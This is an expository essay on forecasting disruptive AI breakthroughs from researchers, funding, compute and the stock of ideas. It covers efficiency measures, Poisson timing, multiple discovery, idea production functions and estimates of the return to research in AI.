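# Forecasting disruptive AI breakthroughs from researchers, funding and the stock of ideas

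## What a breakthrough is and which inputs are meant to predict it

Forecasters can predict how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will develop by extending the trend of past results. They can also estimate progress from the inputs to research (people, money, computing power and ideas). *Modeling Progress in AI* outlined a plan for the second approach as early as 2015, relating progress to research effort, hardware and data, but the plan required figures that researchers had not yet gathered.

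Large, rare advances are the hardest to forecast from researchers, funding and the stock of ideas. One example is the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have used since. A forecaster would need to estimate whether doubling the number of people working on AI next year would bring the next advance of that size sooner, and by how much.

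### Breakthroughs and incremental progress

A disruptive advance, or breakthrough, is a new method or finding that changes what later AI research builds on. Incremental progress is an improvement within an existing approach. A better way to adjust a model's learning speed during training is incremental, since researchers can adopt it and otherwise carry on as before. The transformer was a breakthrough because it led most researchers working on language to stop refining the older designs.

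We use five advances in neural networks as reference cases. Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples.

- In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. It gave researchers a practical way to train networks with several layers.
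- AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, won the ImageNet competition in 2012 by a wide margin. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, credit it with starting the wave of interest in neural networks that followed.
- The transformer (2017) compares all the words of a passage with one another at once. It displaced networks that read text one word at a time, of which the LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the standard type.
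- Large-scale pretraining means training one general model on a huge body of text before adapting it to particular tasks. OpenAI made the case for it with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and much of the field turned from new designs to larger models.
- In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to reason in writing before it answers. Other developers soon built reasoning models of their own.

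Pretraining is on the list because it changed what later researchers built on. It needed no new type of network, so a definition of "breakthrough" limited to new mechanisms would exclude it. Nobody can know on the day of publication whether a paper will change what later researchers build on. Some researchers try to measure this from later citations, with a score called the CD index, but citations take years to build up.

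### How large a "transformer-sized" advance is

The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Compute is computing power, counted in arithmetic operations. If reaching the same performance took 100 units of compute last year and takes 50 this year, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

Hernandez and Brown made the first measurement of this kind for neural networks. They retrained a series of image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means compute efficiency doubled about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a statistical estimate of the doubling time that is shorter, about nine months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about eight months in *Algorithmic progress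 in language models* (2024), using more than 200 published evaluations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply with gains in hardware and spending. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a developer who uses twice the compute, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, and so has four times the "effective compute".

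The same measure can be applied to a single innovation. Its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which users of the old method would have to increase their compute to match the new one. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. A gain of 7 equals nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers side by side and estimated much larger gains of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. They extrapolated these figures from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable values), which are tiny by current standards, and small errors in the slope of their curves would change the results considerably. For reasoning models, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated a gain of around 10 on some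 mathematics and science tests, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. Part of that gain comes from the extra computation these models use for each answer.

Central estimates of the gain from the transformer, probably the best-studied breakthrough in the field, range from 7-fold to several hundred-fold. Part of the disagreement comes from scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the compute available, so a single multiplier cannot describe it. This also makes breakthroughs hard to recognise early, because a method that will matter greatly at large scale may look modest in a small experiment.

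The two studies also differ on how progress arrives. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula in which efficiency improves at a constant exponential rate, so their main estimate could hardly have shown uneven progress. Gundlach and colleagues tested components separately. Most of the refinements they tried, such as new activation functions and positional encodings, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The move from LSTM to transformer made up 72% of the total gain they could account for at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that long periods of refinement alternate with rare changes of architecture. If so, a forecaster who extends the smooth trend is assuming that the next rare change will come in time to sustain it.

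Algorithmic efficiency has two further weaknesses as a measure of breakthroughs. First, its growth rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of modern models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Second, it compares the compute needed for results that were already achievable, so it misses new abilities. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities probably account for more of AI's progress than the efficiency gains they had measured.

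### Rate, date and content

A forecaster might try to predict the average rate of breakthroughs, the date of the next one, or its content. A forecaster who can predict one of these may be unable to predict the others. For example, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones or on what day.

Forecasts of the content of AI breakthroughs have a poor record. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for predicting how fast AI systems will improve at tasks they can already do to some degree, but badly for tasks they cannot yet do. He reproduces a table of what AI could and could not do from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. Economists who described AI in the 2010s as a technology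 that makes prediction cheap were extrapolating from the methods of their day, before the field shifted to generative models.

It can be hard to predict when an AI capability will jump, even where average progress is steady. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of general-purpose models, which became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually with size. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

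Research inputs are most directly useful for predicting the rate of breakthroughs. Knowing how many researchers there are does not help predict which idea will work. Inputs can help predict when a breakthrough will happen only if someone already knows roughly what remains to be done, which is why the stock of ideas counts as an input.

### The four inputs and how they are entangled

The inputs are researchers, funding, computing power and the stock of ideas. The usual unit for researchers is the researcher-year, one person working for one year. In an early attempt to estimate the size of the field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jonah Sinick and a co-author argued that funding, computing power and quality-adjusted researcher-years are more useful to a forecaster than calendar years. Quality is difficult to measure, since a head count gives a first-year student and the inventor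 of a new architecture the same weight.

Computing power goes partly into training the models that companies release and partly into trying out ideas. Forecasters call the second part experimental compute, and it contributes most directly to discovery.

The stock of ideas consists of what researchers already know and can develop or combine, plus the promising ideas that no one has tried. Some of these ideas come from other fields, as when AI researchers borrowed methods from statistics. No agency publishes a figure for the stock, yet it may determine whether the other inputs have any effect. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that if the United States had spent 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work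 on. A decade later they had, and funding then led to rapid progress. The paper is about human-level AI, but on any research problem, extra people help most when there are separate, known tasks for them to do.

These inputs do not vary independently. Money pays for both salaries and chips, so treating funding, researchers and compute as three separate causes means counting some of the same dollars twice. How the money is divided between salaries and chips depends on what is scarce. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers, more said they would prioritise talent than compute if they had extra funding.

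Success also attracts money. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012, the year of AlexNet, to $40 billion in 2018. They thought this investment probably helped sustain algorithmic progress. A chart of funding and breakthroughs rising together would look much the same whether funding caused the breakthroughs, breakthroughs attracted the funding, or both.

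### Elasticity, chance and the opening question

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.4, ten percent more researchers yield about four percent more progress, and doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Doubling would also double progress if the elasticity were 1, and would have no effect if it were 0.

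The closest thing to a direct estimate of how AI researcher effort affects progress is a survey of opinions. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), machine learning researchers estimated how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the past decade with half as much researcher effort. Their median answer was 25% less, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.4. They thought progress would have been 35% lower with half the funding, and 60% lower if hardware costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold.

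*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a larger survey, held a year later, in which respondents again ranked cheaper computing as the most important input and put researcher effort among the least important. Answers varied widely, and so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that the organisers suspected some had misread the question. Both surveys asked about AI capabilities in general, which incremental work also improves, so the figure of 0.4 is only a placeholder for breakthroughs.

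Even a reliable elasticity would not determine when the next breakthrough comes. The simplest model of the timing is a Poisson process, in which events occur at random and independently of one another, at a fixed average rate. If the average is λ events a year, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Three further reference advances followed AlexNet in the twelve years to 2024, which makes λ 0.25. The chance of a breakthrough in any given year is then 22%, and the chance of eight years without one is about 14%. Because the events are independent, a long wait does not raise the chance of a breakthrough in the following year.

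The opening question now has a rough numerical form. Suppose that the number of researchers doubles, stays there and takes effect at once:

| Elasticity of breakthroughs to researchers | Average wait for the next one | Chance of one within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 22% |
| 0.4 | about 3 years | 28% |
| 1 | 2 years | 39% |

By the surveyed researchers' figure, doubling the field's size brings the next breakthrough forward by about a year on average. Observers would have trouble noticing the change, because the doubled field would average about 2.6 breakthroughs over eight years, compared with two at its old size. It would still have roughly an even chance of producing two or fewer in that time.

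Breakthroughs fit the Poisson model only loosely, because one advance can change the odds of the next. For example, OpenAI could not have built o1 without pretraining and the transformer. The estimated rate also depends partly on which reference cases the forecaster picks in hindsight.

Researchers and forecasters disagree about what belongs in the table's first column, and about whether this kind of forecasting makes sense at all. Those who think that advances follow effort expect a larger research workforce to produce more breakthroughs, whichever years they fall in. Others argue that each advance takes more effort than the last, so a growing field may only maintain its old rate of progress. Those who think computing power sets the pace expect extra researchers to add little unless they also have more chips for training models and running experiments. Sceptics of the whole approach hold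 that breakthroughs depend on ideas and accidents that counts of people, money or machines cannot capture.

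## The view that breakthroughs follow research effort

On the first of the competing views, the number of breakthroughs in a year depends mainly on how many researchers are looking for them and how good their tools are. Who makes which breakthrough is a matter of luck, but the total should rise with research effort.

### Multiple discovery

The oldest evidence for this view is multiple discovery, in which several people make the same advance independently at about the same time. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes two of them, the steamboat, which five men claimed to have invented, and the electric railway, which at least six claimed to have developed independently. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway and the electric motor both existed.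 They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable when its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it, although nobody can know in advance what it will be.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning one that several people make independently, so the discoveries that need a special explanation are those that only one person made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton also cited scientists' worry about priority. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains the argument, researchers hurry because they expect a rival to make the same discovery, and many apparently single discoveries would have been multiples if one person had not published first.

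In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. These conditions correspond to two of the inputs in AI forecasting, the stock of ideas and the number of researchers.

Merton pointed out that historical records seldom include the people who tried and failed to solve a problem, so nobody knows how many scientists, and how able, a problem needs before a solution within a given time becomes likely. He warned that funders who support only one team per problem, to avoid duplicated work, may make a discovery much less certain.

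He thought duplicate discoveries were also useful because scientists often overlook a discovery the first time. In AI, for example, Paul Werbos described how to apply backpropagation to neural networks years before the method became popular in 1986.

Merton's account also allows for genius. In his view, one great scientist does the work of many less talented ones, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. This complicates measuring research effort by headcount, but it doesn't contradict the idea that discoveries follow effort.

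### How common multiples are, and whether they are the same discovery

A list of selected cases shows that people sometimes make the same discovery independently, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy gathered studies that cover a whole population of ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of them. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented first involved about 0.02% of patents.

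Clancy then estimated how long it would take for someone else to publish an idea if its discoverer gave up. If the chance of that is 2–3% each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years. The calculation assumes that the annual chance stays constant and is the same for all ideas, and he doubts both assumptions.

Periods when scientists could not read each other's work also suggest that discoveries can be delayed for a long time. During the First World War, papers from the two sides grew steadily less alike. When Soviet work became accessible around 1990, American mathematicians found much that was new to them. One of them, Persi Diaconis, got help with a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years.

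These figures describe average papers rather than breakthroughs. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. When researchers can see that a problem matters, many of them work on it, which makes duplicate discoveries likely. This supports the effort view for well-known open problems, but less so for advances whose importance became clear only afterwards, since few researchers would have been working on them.

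Critics also object that many multiples are different discoveries grouped under one name. Broader descriptions produce more multiples. "The steamboat", for example, covers early boats that differed from one another. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that the count of multiples depends heavily on checking each case. They used citation patterns to find pairs of physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in nearly the same way, and examined the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. In 34 of them, the authors acknowledged an independent discovery of the same thing. Another 30 came from the same authors publishing one finding in more than one paper, and 16 were not simultaneous discoveries.

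Li, Lin and Wu (2025) defend the idea of multiples in *Is Science Inevitable?* with a looser test they call functional equivalence. Two papers pass it if each displaces the same earlier work in answering the same kind of question. In 1936 Alonzo Church reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems with the λ-calculus, and Alan Turing did so soon afterwards with an imaginary computing machine. The constructions are different, but either could have served as the basis for later work. Li and colleagues also think science would have advanced if Rosalind Franklin's 1953 account of DNA had prevailed instead of James Watson and Francis Crick's.

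To look for such cases on a large scale, they selected 12,564 highly cited papers with high CD index scores and grouped those that displaced the same reference. This method can group papers that replaced the same predecessor without finding the same thing. It can also miss true multiples that cite each other, because those citations lower their CD index scores. Kim and colleagues calculate that one of the two 1974 papers announcing the J/ψ particle would have scored 0.80 on its own, but citations between the pair reduced its score to −0.64.

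If different researchers would make functionally equivalent discoveries, that is enough for forecasting the rate of breakthroughs, because the average wait is the same whether Church or Turing makes the next one. It is not enough for forecasting their content.

### Chance and duplicated work

Multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person, can also arise by chance. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who collected 1,434 of them, treats chance combinations of ideas as the primary cause of scientific creativity. In his theory, genius and the spirit of the age only raise or lower the odds of a discovery.

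To illustrate the objection with a Poisson model, suppose that a hundred discoveries are possible in some period and that each has one successful finder on average. By chance, about 37 would have no finder, 37 would have one and 26 would have two or more. Historians would find many discoveries made independently by two or more people, but none of the hundred was inevitable, because each could have been among the more than a third that nobody made.

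Supporters of the effort view can accept all this, because in such a model the odds of a discovery depend on how many people are searching. If the number of searchers doubles, the average rises to two finders per discovery. The number of discoveries nobody makes falls from 37 to about 14, so the number somebody makes rises from 63 to 86. Doubling the effort produces 37% more discoveries because much of the extra work goes into finding things that others also find.

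The same model shows a tension in the argument from multiple discovery, because evidence that a breakthrough would have come anyway is also evidence that additional researchers would mostly have repeated one another's work, though they might have brought the breakthrough forward. If only about 2.5% of discoveries are duplicates, as for ordinary papers, the average number of finders per possible discovery is roughly 0.05. Researchers then rarely duplicate each other's work, and doubling their number nearly doubles the discoveries, but no particular discovery is close to inevitable. If duplicates are common, each discovery is more likely to be made by someone, but each extra researcher adds fewer new ones.

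Real multiple discoveries don't follow the simple Poisson pattern. Li and colleagues found a long tail in their own data, Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's collection and the protein records, with many independent finders for a few discoveries and very few for most. One likely reason is that researchers spread themselves unevenly over problems. If so, the effect of adding researchers depends on which problems they work on.

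### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones gave the relation between effort and discovery its standard mathematical form in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Economists call it the idea production function. Apart from a constant that sets the units, it is:

rate of new ideas = L^λ · A^(1−β)

- L is research effort, usually the number of researchers at work.
- A is the existing level of knowledge. When forecasters apply the equation to AI, they often use algorithmic efficiency for A.
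- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the rate of new ideas with respect to effort. It is below 1 if some researchers duplicate each other's work. In the Poisson example above, the result of doubling corresponds to a λ of about 0.45.
- β (beta) describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate for ever. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find, in the sense that the same number of researchers produces a falling percentage rate of growth.

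When β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still speeds up research, but not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. When β is 1, existing knowledge has no effect on the pace of research, so a fixed workforce adds the same absolute amount each year. When β is above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks each year, as it would if researchers had already made the easy discoveries.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. A field starts with 100 units of knowledge and adds 10 a year. Then the number of researchers doubles and stays at the new level. Since 2^0.5 is about 1.41, the field now adds about 14 units a year, and growth jumps from 10% to about 14%.

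After ten years the field has about 241 units, compared with 200 if it had not expanded. By then its growth rate has fallen to just under 6%, close to the 5% it would otherwise have had. The enlarged field's lead in knowledge approaches 41% in the long run, but its faster growth does not last.

Knowledge can grow at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of L. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. In the example it is one half, so if the number of researchers doubled every five years, knowledge would double every ten.

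A forecast therefore needs values of λ and β for AI, which researchers have estimated with very mixed results. The 0.4 from the AI Impacts survey can serve as a rough guess at λ, but it contains no information about β. The equation also treats knowledge as a single quantity, A, and a breakthrough is only an unusually large addition to it. Predicting breakthroughs requires a further assumption, such as that they make up a constant share of all progress.

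Some recent forecasts for AI rest on the same reasoning. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI labour begins to rival human labour, the combined research effort would grow fast enough to bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. In Jones's terms, this is a forecast about L, and how much progress would follow depends on λ and β. MacAskill expects smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

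### Five decades of AI inputs and outputs

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) is the most direct attempt to fit an equation of this kind to the history of AI. It uses two inputs. The first, K, is the stock of computing power in the United States, which they calculated by dividing each year's investment in computers by the price of computing, adding up the results and subtracting depreciation. The second, L, is the number of people classified in US statistics as computer systems analysts and computer scientists.

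They measured output by counting the AI papers and AI patents that appear each year and by tracking performance in computer chess, text prediction and image classification. They also created the Aggregate State of the Art in ML (ASOTA) Index, which combines results on 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets. The index rises when a new system beats the best earlier score on any of these pairs, and benchmarks that attract more entries carry more weight.

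They joined inputs to outputs with a Cobb-Douglas production function, an equation that economists have used since the 1920s:

Y = P · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output and P is productivity. The exponents α and 1−α are the elasticities of output with respect to computing power and researchers. Because they sum to 1, doubling both inputs doubles output.

Douglas and Verstyuk estimated α from payrolls, rather than using the usual method of choosing the value that best fits the output data. In a competitive market, a business that allocates its spending optimally spends a share of its revenue on each input equal to that input's exponent. In the US scientific research and development industry in 2017, about 80% of value added went to employees, which gives researchers an exponent of 0.80 and leaves 0.20 for computing power. The corresponding figure for capital in the US economy as a whole is about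 0.45. They regard 0.20 as an upper limit because the share that doesn't go to employees also covers other costs, such as energy.

With α fixed this way, they fitted only one number for each output, the average productivity, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its shape. The table gives the share of variation in each series that the model accounts for (R²), calculated on logarithms.

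| Output measure | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents per year | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers per year | 26 | 0.88 |
| Computer chess rating | 22 | 0.79 |
| ASOTA Index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification | 12 | 0.66 |

Over the whole period, papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. An exponent of 0.20 on computing power accounts for this difference, because each doubling of computing power then produces a fifth of a doubling in output. Growth in the number of researchers raises output further. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that cheaper computing has been the main driver of progress, because computing power has grown so fast, but that output responds far more to a given percentage increase in researchers. By their exponents, doubling the number of researchers alone would raise output by 74%,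 compared with 15% for doubling computing power alone.

The benchmark measures grew much faster than papers and patents, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. This may be partly because AI's share of all computing has risen, while the model assumes it is constant. Revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips that modern AI uses, rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the training compute of leading AI models doubled about every six months after 2010. If all computing power for AI had grown at that rate, output would double every 2.5 years with an exponent of 0.20. That is close to the benchmark results, but the model would then fit the number of papers less well.

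They also report that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and stalled ideas that they date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, do not stand out as exceptions to the model. If this result were solid, it would strongly support the effort view, because it would mean that the ordinary growth of inputs explains even the field's worst years.

### How much the fit proves

Two quantities that both grow over time tend to correlate even if they are unrelated. If each grows at a constant percentage rate, their logarithms are straight lines and correlate perfectly. Douglas and Verstyuk can answer that they took the slope from the inputs and payroll data rather than choosing it to match the outputs, so it could have been badly wrong. They also have a reason for not fitting α directly. Managers hire more people and buy more computers when research is going well, so a fitted exponent would include the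 effect of research progress on the inputs.

That answer is persuasive, but an R² of around 0.7 is weak evidence that a model has the growth rate right. If output rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a model that predicts only half the growth rate still has an R² of 0.75 once its average level is adjusted to match. The actual scores for the ASOTA Index, language modelling and image classification are all lower. Douglas and Verstyuk's model does fit better than the assumption that output doubles every two years, which is the comparison they report. A harder test would check whether changes in the growth of inputs predict later changes in the growth of outputs, but they acknowledge that a few decades of yearly figures make a small sample.

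The result for the AI winters is weaker still. Before 2000 the data have one observation per decade, so the first winter falls between the observations for 1970 and 1980. The inputs also cover computing in general, so the number of computer scientists and the stock of computers could keep growing while AI laboratories lost their funding. The model therefore cannot show whether a fall in AI research effort leads to a fall in AI progress.

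The outputs are also imperfect measures of breakthroughs. Writing papers is part of a researcher's job, so the number of papers rises with the number of researchers almost by definition. A count of papers from 2017 gives the one that introduced the transformer the same weight as any minor refinement. Benchmarks are better in this respect because they record performance, and a method as useful as the transformer would raise scores on many tasks at once. But many small improvements would also raise the ASOTA Index, which does not distinguish them from a single breakthrough.

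The exponent of 0.80 has a similar limitation, because it reflects how research organisations of all kinds divide their money, and most of what they pay for is routine work. Responses to the AI Impacts survey imply an elasticity of about 0.65 for cheaper hardware, well above the figure for researchers. Neither source is strong evidence about breakthroughs, since the survey collects opinions and the exponent is based on pay. But they disagree about which input matters more, so the good fit in the table should not give a forecaster much confidence in 0.80.

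Finally, the model has no counterpart to β. Productivity varies around a fixed average, so the same researchers with the same computers should produce as many papers in 2020 as in 1980. In the data, papers and patents mostly lie above the model's predictions in the earlier decades and below them in the most recent one. Falling research productivity would produce that pattern. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest the cause could instead be that 0.20 is too high for the earlier decades, which would make the predicted growth too steep. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

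## The view that each advance costs more than the last

Douglas and Verstyuk's model does not allow for research becoming harder over time, although there are some signs in their data on papers and patents that it has. Many economists think research gets harder in most fields, which would mean β in the idea production function is above 0.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), presents the best-known evidence for this view. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. A team of fixed size that improves a technology by the same percentage every year has constant research productivity, but if the team has to keep growing to maintain that percentage, its research productivity is falling.

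For this calculation, Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a highly educated worker, rather than counting people. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired if all of it had gone on salaries, so spending on equipment also counts as research effort. By this measure, an AI company that spends most of its research budget on chips has far more "effective" researchers than human researchers.

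Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth of roughly 35% a year held for nearly half a century, but by the time of the study the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2017 working-paper version, they put the average fall in research productivity at 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years.

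"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell about 5% a year for crop yields and for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease, and around 10% a year for the average company in a large American sample. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Because research productivity is growth divided by research effort, it would have fallen by a factor of 23 even if growth had stayed the same. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

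These results imply that keeping progress steady takes more and more research effort. In semiconductors, the research workforce had to grow by about 7% a year, doubling every decade, to keep chips improving at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast, since researchers who find more ideas each year also reach the harder ones sooner. By that reasoning, research productivity in AI should be falling much faster than in chips, because AI companies have expanded their research far more quickly.

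### Easy ideas first, and the burden of knowledge

Economists offer two main explanations for why ideas might get harder to find. One is that researchers try the easy and promising ideas first, leaving the harder ones for later. The other is the burden of knowledge. Before researchers can add to a field, they have to learn what earlier generations discovered, and the amount to learn keeps growing. They can train for longer, or specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, but either way each new result takes more labour. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were filing their first patents at a later age and that research teams were growing.

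Breakthroughs could relieve both problems for a time. The transformer gave researchers a new design with many untried variations, some of them easy to test. Newcomers could also skip much of the literature on LSTMs. If this is typical, advances take increasing effort while researchers refine one approach, then less when a new one replaces it. Averages over several decades, like those for Moore's Law, would hide this cycle.

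An informal analysis posted online tested the burden-of-knowledge idea on AI papers. It covered 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, going back to the early 1980s, and 1,422 prominent preprints from 2012 onwards. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both grew over time, and they grew faster among the preprints. Other researchers had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

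This is weak evidence that AI research has become harder. Students now face more pressure to publish, and they can get more papers by joining several teams. Authors may also cite more because customs have changed or because papers are easier to find. Large experiments need more engineers, regardless of how much the field already knows. A stronger test would track researchers' age at first publication and how narrowly they specialise, as the studies of mathematics and economics did. The AI analysis did neither, and its author said the result slightly strengthened a belief he already held for other reasons.

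### Estimates for chess engines and other software

In an early test on AI performance, Tamay Besiroglu studied 93 machine-learning benchmarks and found signs of falling research productivity. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) later compared several ways of estimating λ and β and applied them to software. They added random variation to Jones's equation so that progress could fluctuate and occasionally jump, then looked for the values that best fitted the data.

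Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used its ratings between 2013 and 2024 to work out how much less computing each version needed to play as well as an earlier one. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program. This measure is closer to experimental compute than to a count of researchers.

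Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives a return to research of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If testing grew by 10% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by about 8% a year. The model fitted significantly better than one in which testing had no effect (p = 0.004). The researchers still call the evidence weak because they could not correct for the possibility that developers run more tests when the program is already improving quickly.

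A simpler method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing, gives a misleading result on the same data. Over the period, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which implies a return of 2.4, about three times the fitted value. The division is reliable only once growth has settled at a steady rate. By the fitted return, testing that grows by 23% a year can support efficiency growth of only about 19% in the long run, so Stockfish was still improving much faster than it could sustain.

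Stockfish also had something like a breakthrough in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to judge positions and its efficiency jumped. The fitted model allows for jumps, but jumps this large were rare in Erdil and colleagues' simulations of it. They also made sure to include the jump in the data they fitted before testing the model on later years. Without it, progress in the best-fitting model was nearly smooth. An estimate of λ and β can therefore describe fairly well how much research effort progress takes on average without predicting the largest single advance.

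When Erdil and colleagues applied a similar method to Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, they could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that the correlation between them was 0.974, so 67 years of data were about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Anyone who assumes that effort matters can still estimate the return to research, at around 0.25. But that assumption needs support from outside these data, and the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends on it.

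For each of four other areas of software, they had only one figure for efficiency growth. They combined it with the number of people publishing on the subject and very broad starting assumptions about λ and β.

| Field | Return to research | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
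| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The intervals are wide, and they would be wider if they included uncertainty about the model and the choice of inputs. The starting assumptions also restrict β to positive values, which builds in the premise that ideas get harder to find. The estimates therefore measure only how quickly this happens, relative to the gains from extra effort.

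### The return to research in AI

A similar calculation is possible for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the necessary inputs, although it is mainly about AI systems speeding up their own development. When growth is steady, the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so tripling every year counts as ln 3, or about 1.10.

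Research effort combines people and experimental compute. Estimates of staff growth at leading AI companies range from 2x to 3x a year, and 2.5x is a reasonable middle value. The world's stock of AI chips grows by about 3.3x a year, which can stand in for the growth of experimental compute. To combine them, each input needs a weight equal to its share of research spending. Nobody outside the companies knows these shares. One estimate attributes about a third of the cost of developing models to researchers' salaries, so the calculation below gives people a weight of one third and compute two thirds, purely as an illustration:

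growth rate of effort = ⅓ × ln 2.5 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10

Research effort therefore triples each year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples, the return to research is almost exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same value by assuming both inputs grow threefold.

Swapping the two weights raises the result only to about 1.1, because people and compute grow at similar rates. The result depends much more on the estimate of efficiency growth. Published estimates range from about 1.5x a year for small models to 10x a year for all training improvements combined.

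| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Eventual efficiency growth if effort grows only 1.5x a year | Increase in yearly effort needed to keep the same pace after a 7x efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | about 2.1 | 2.3x | 2.5x |
| 3x | about 1.0 | 1.5x | 7x |
| 1.5x | about 0.4 | 1.2x | about 200x |

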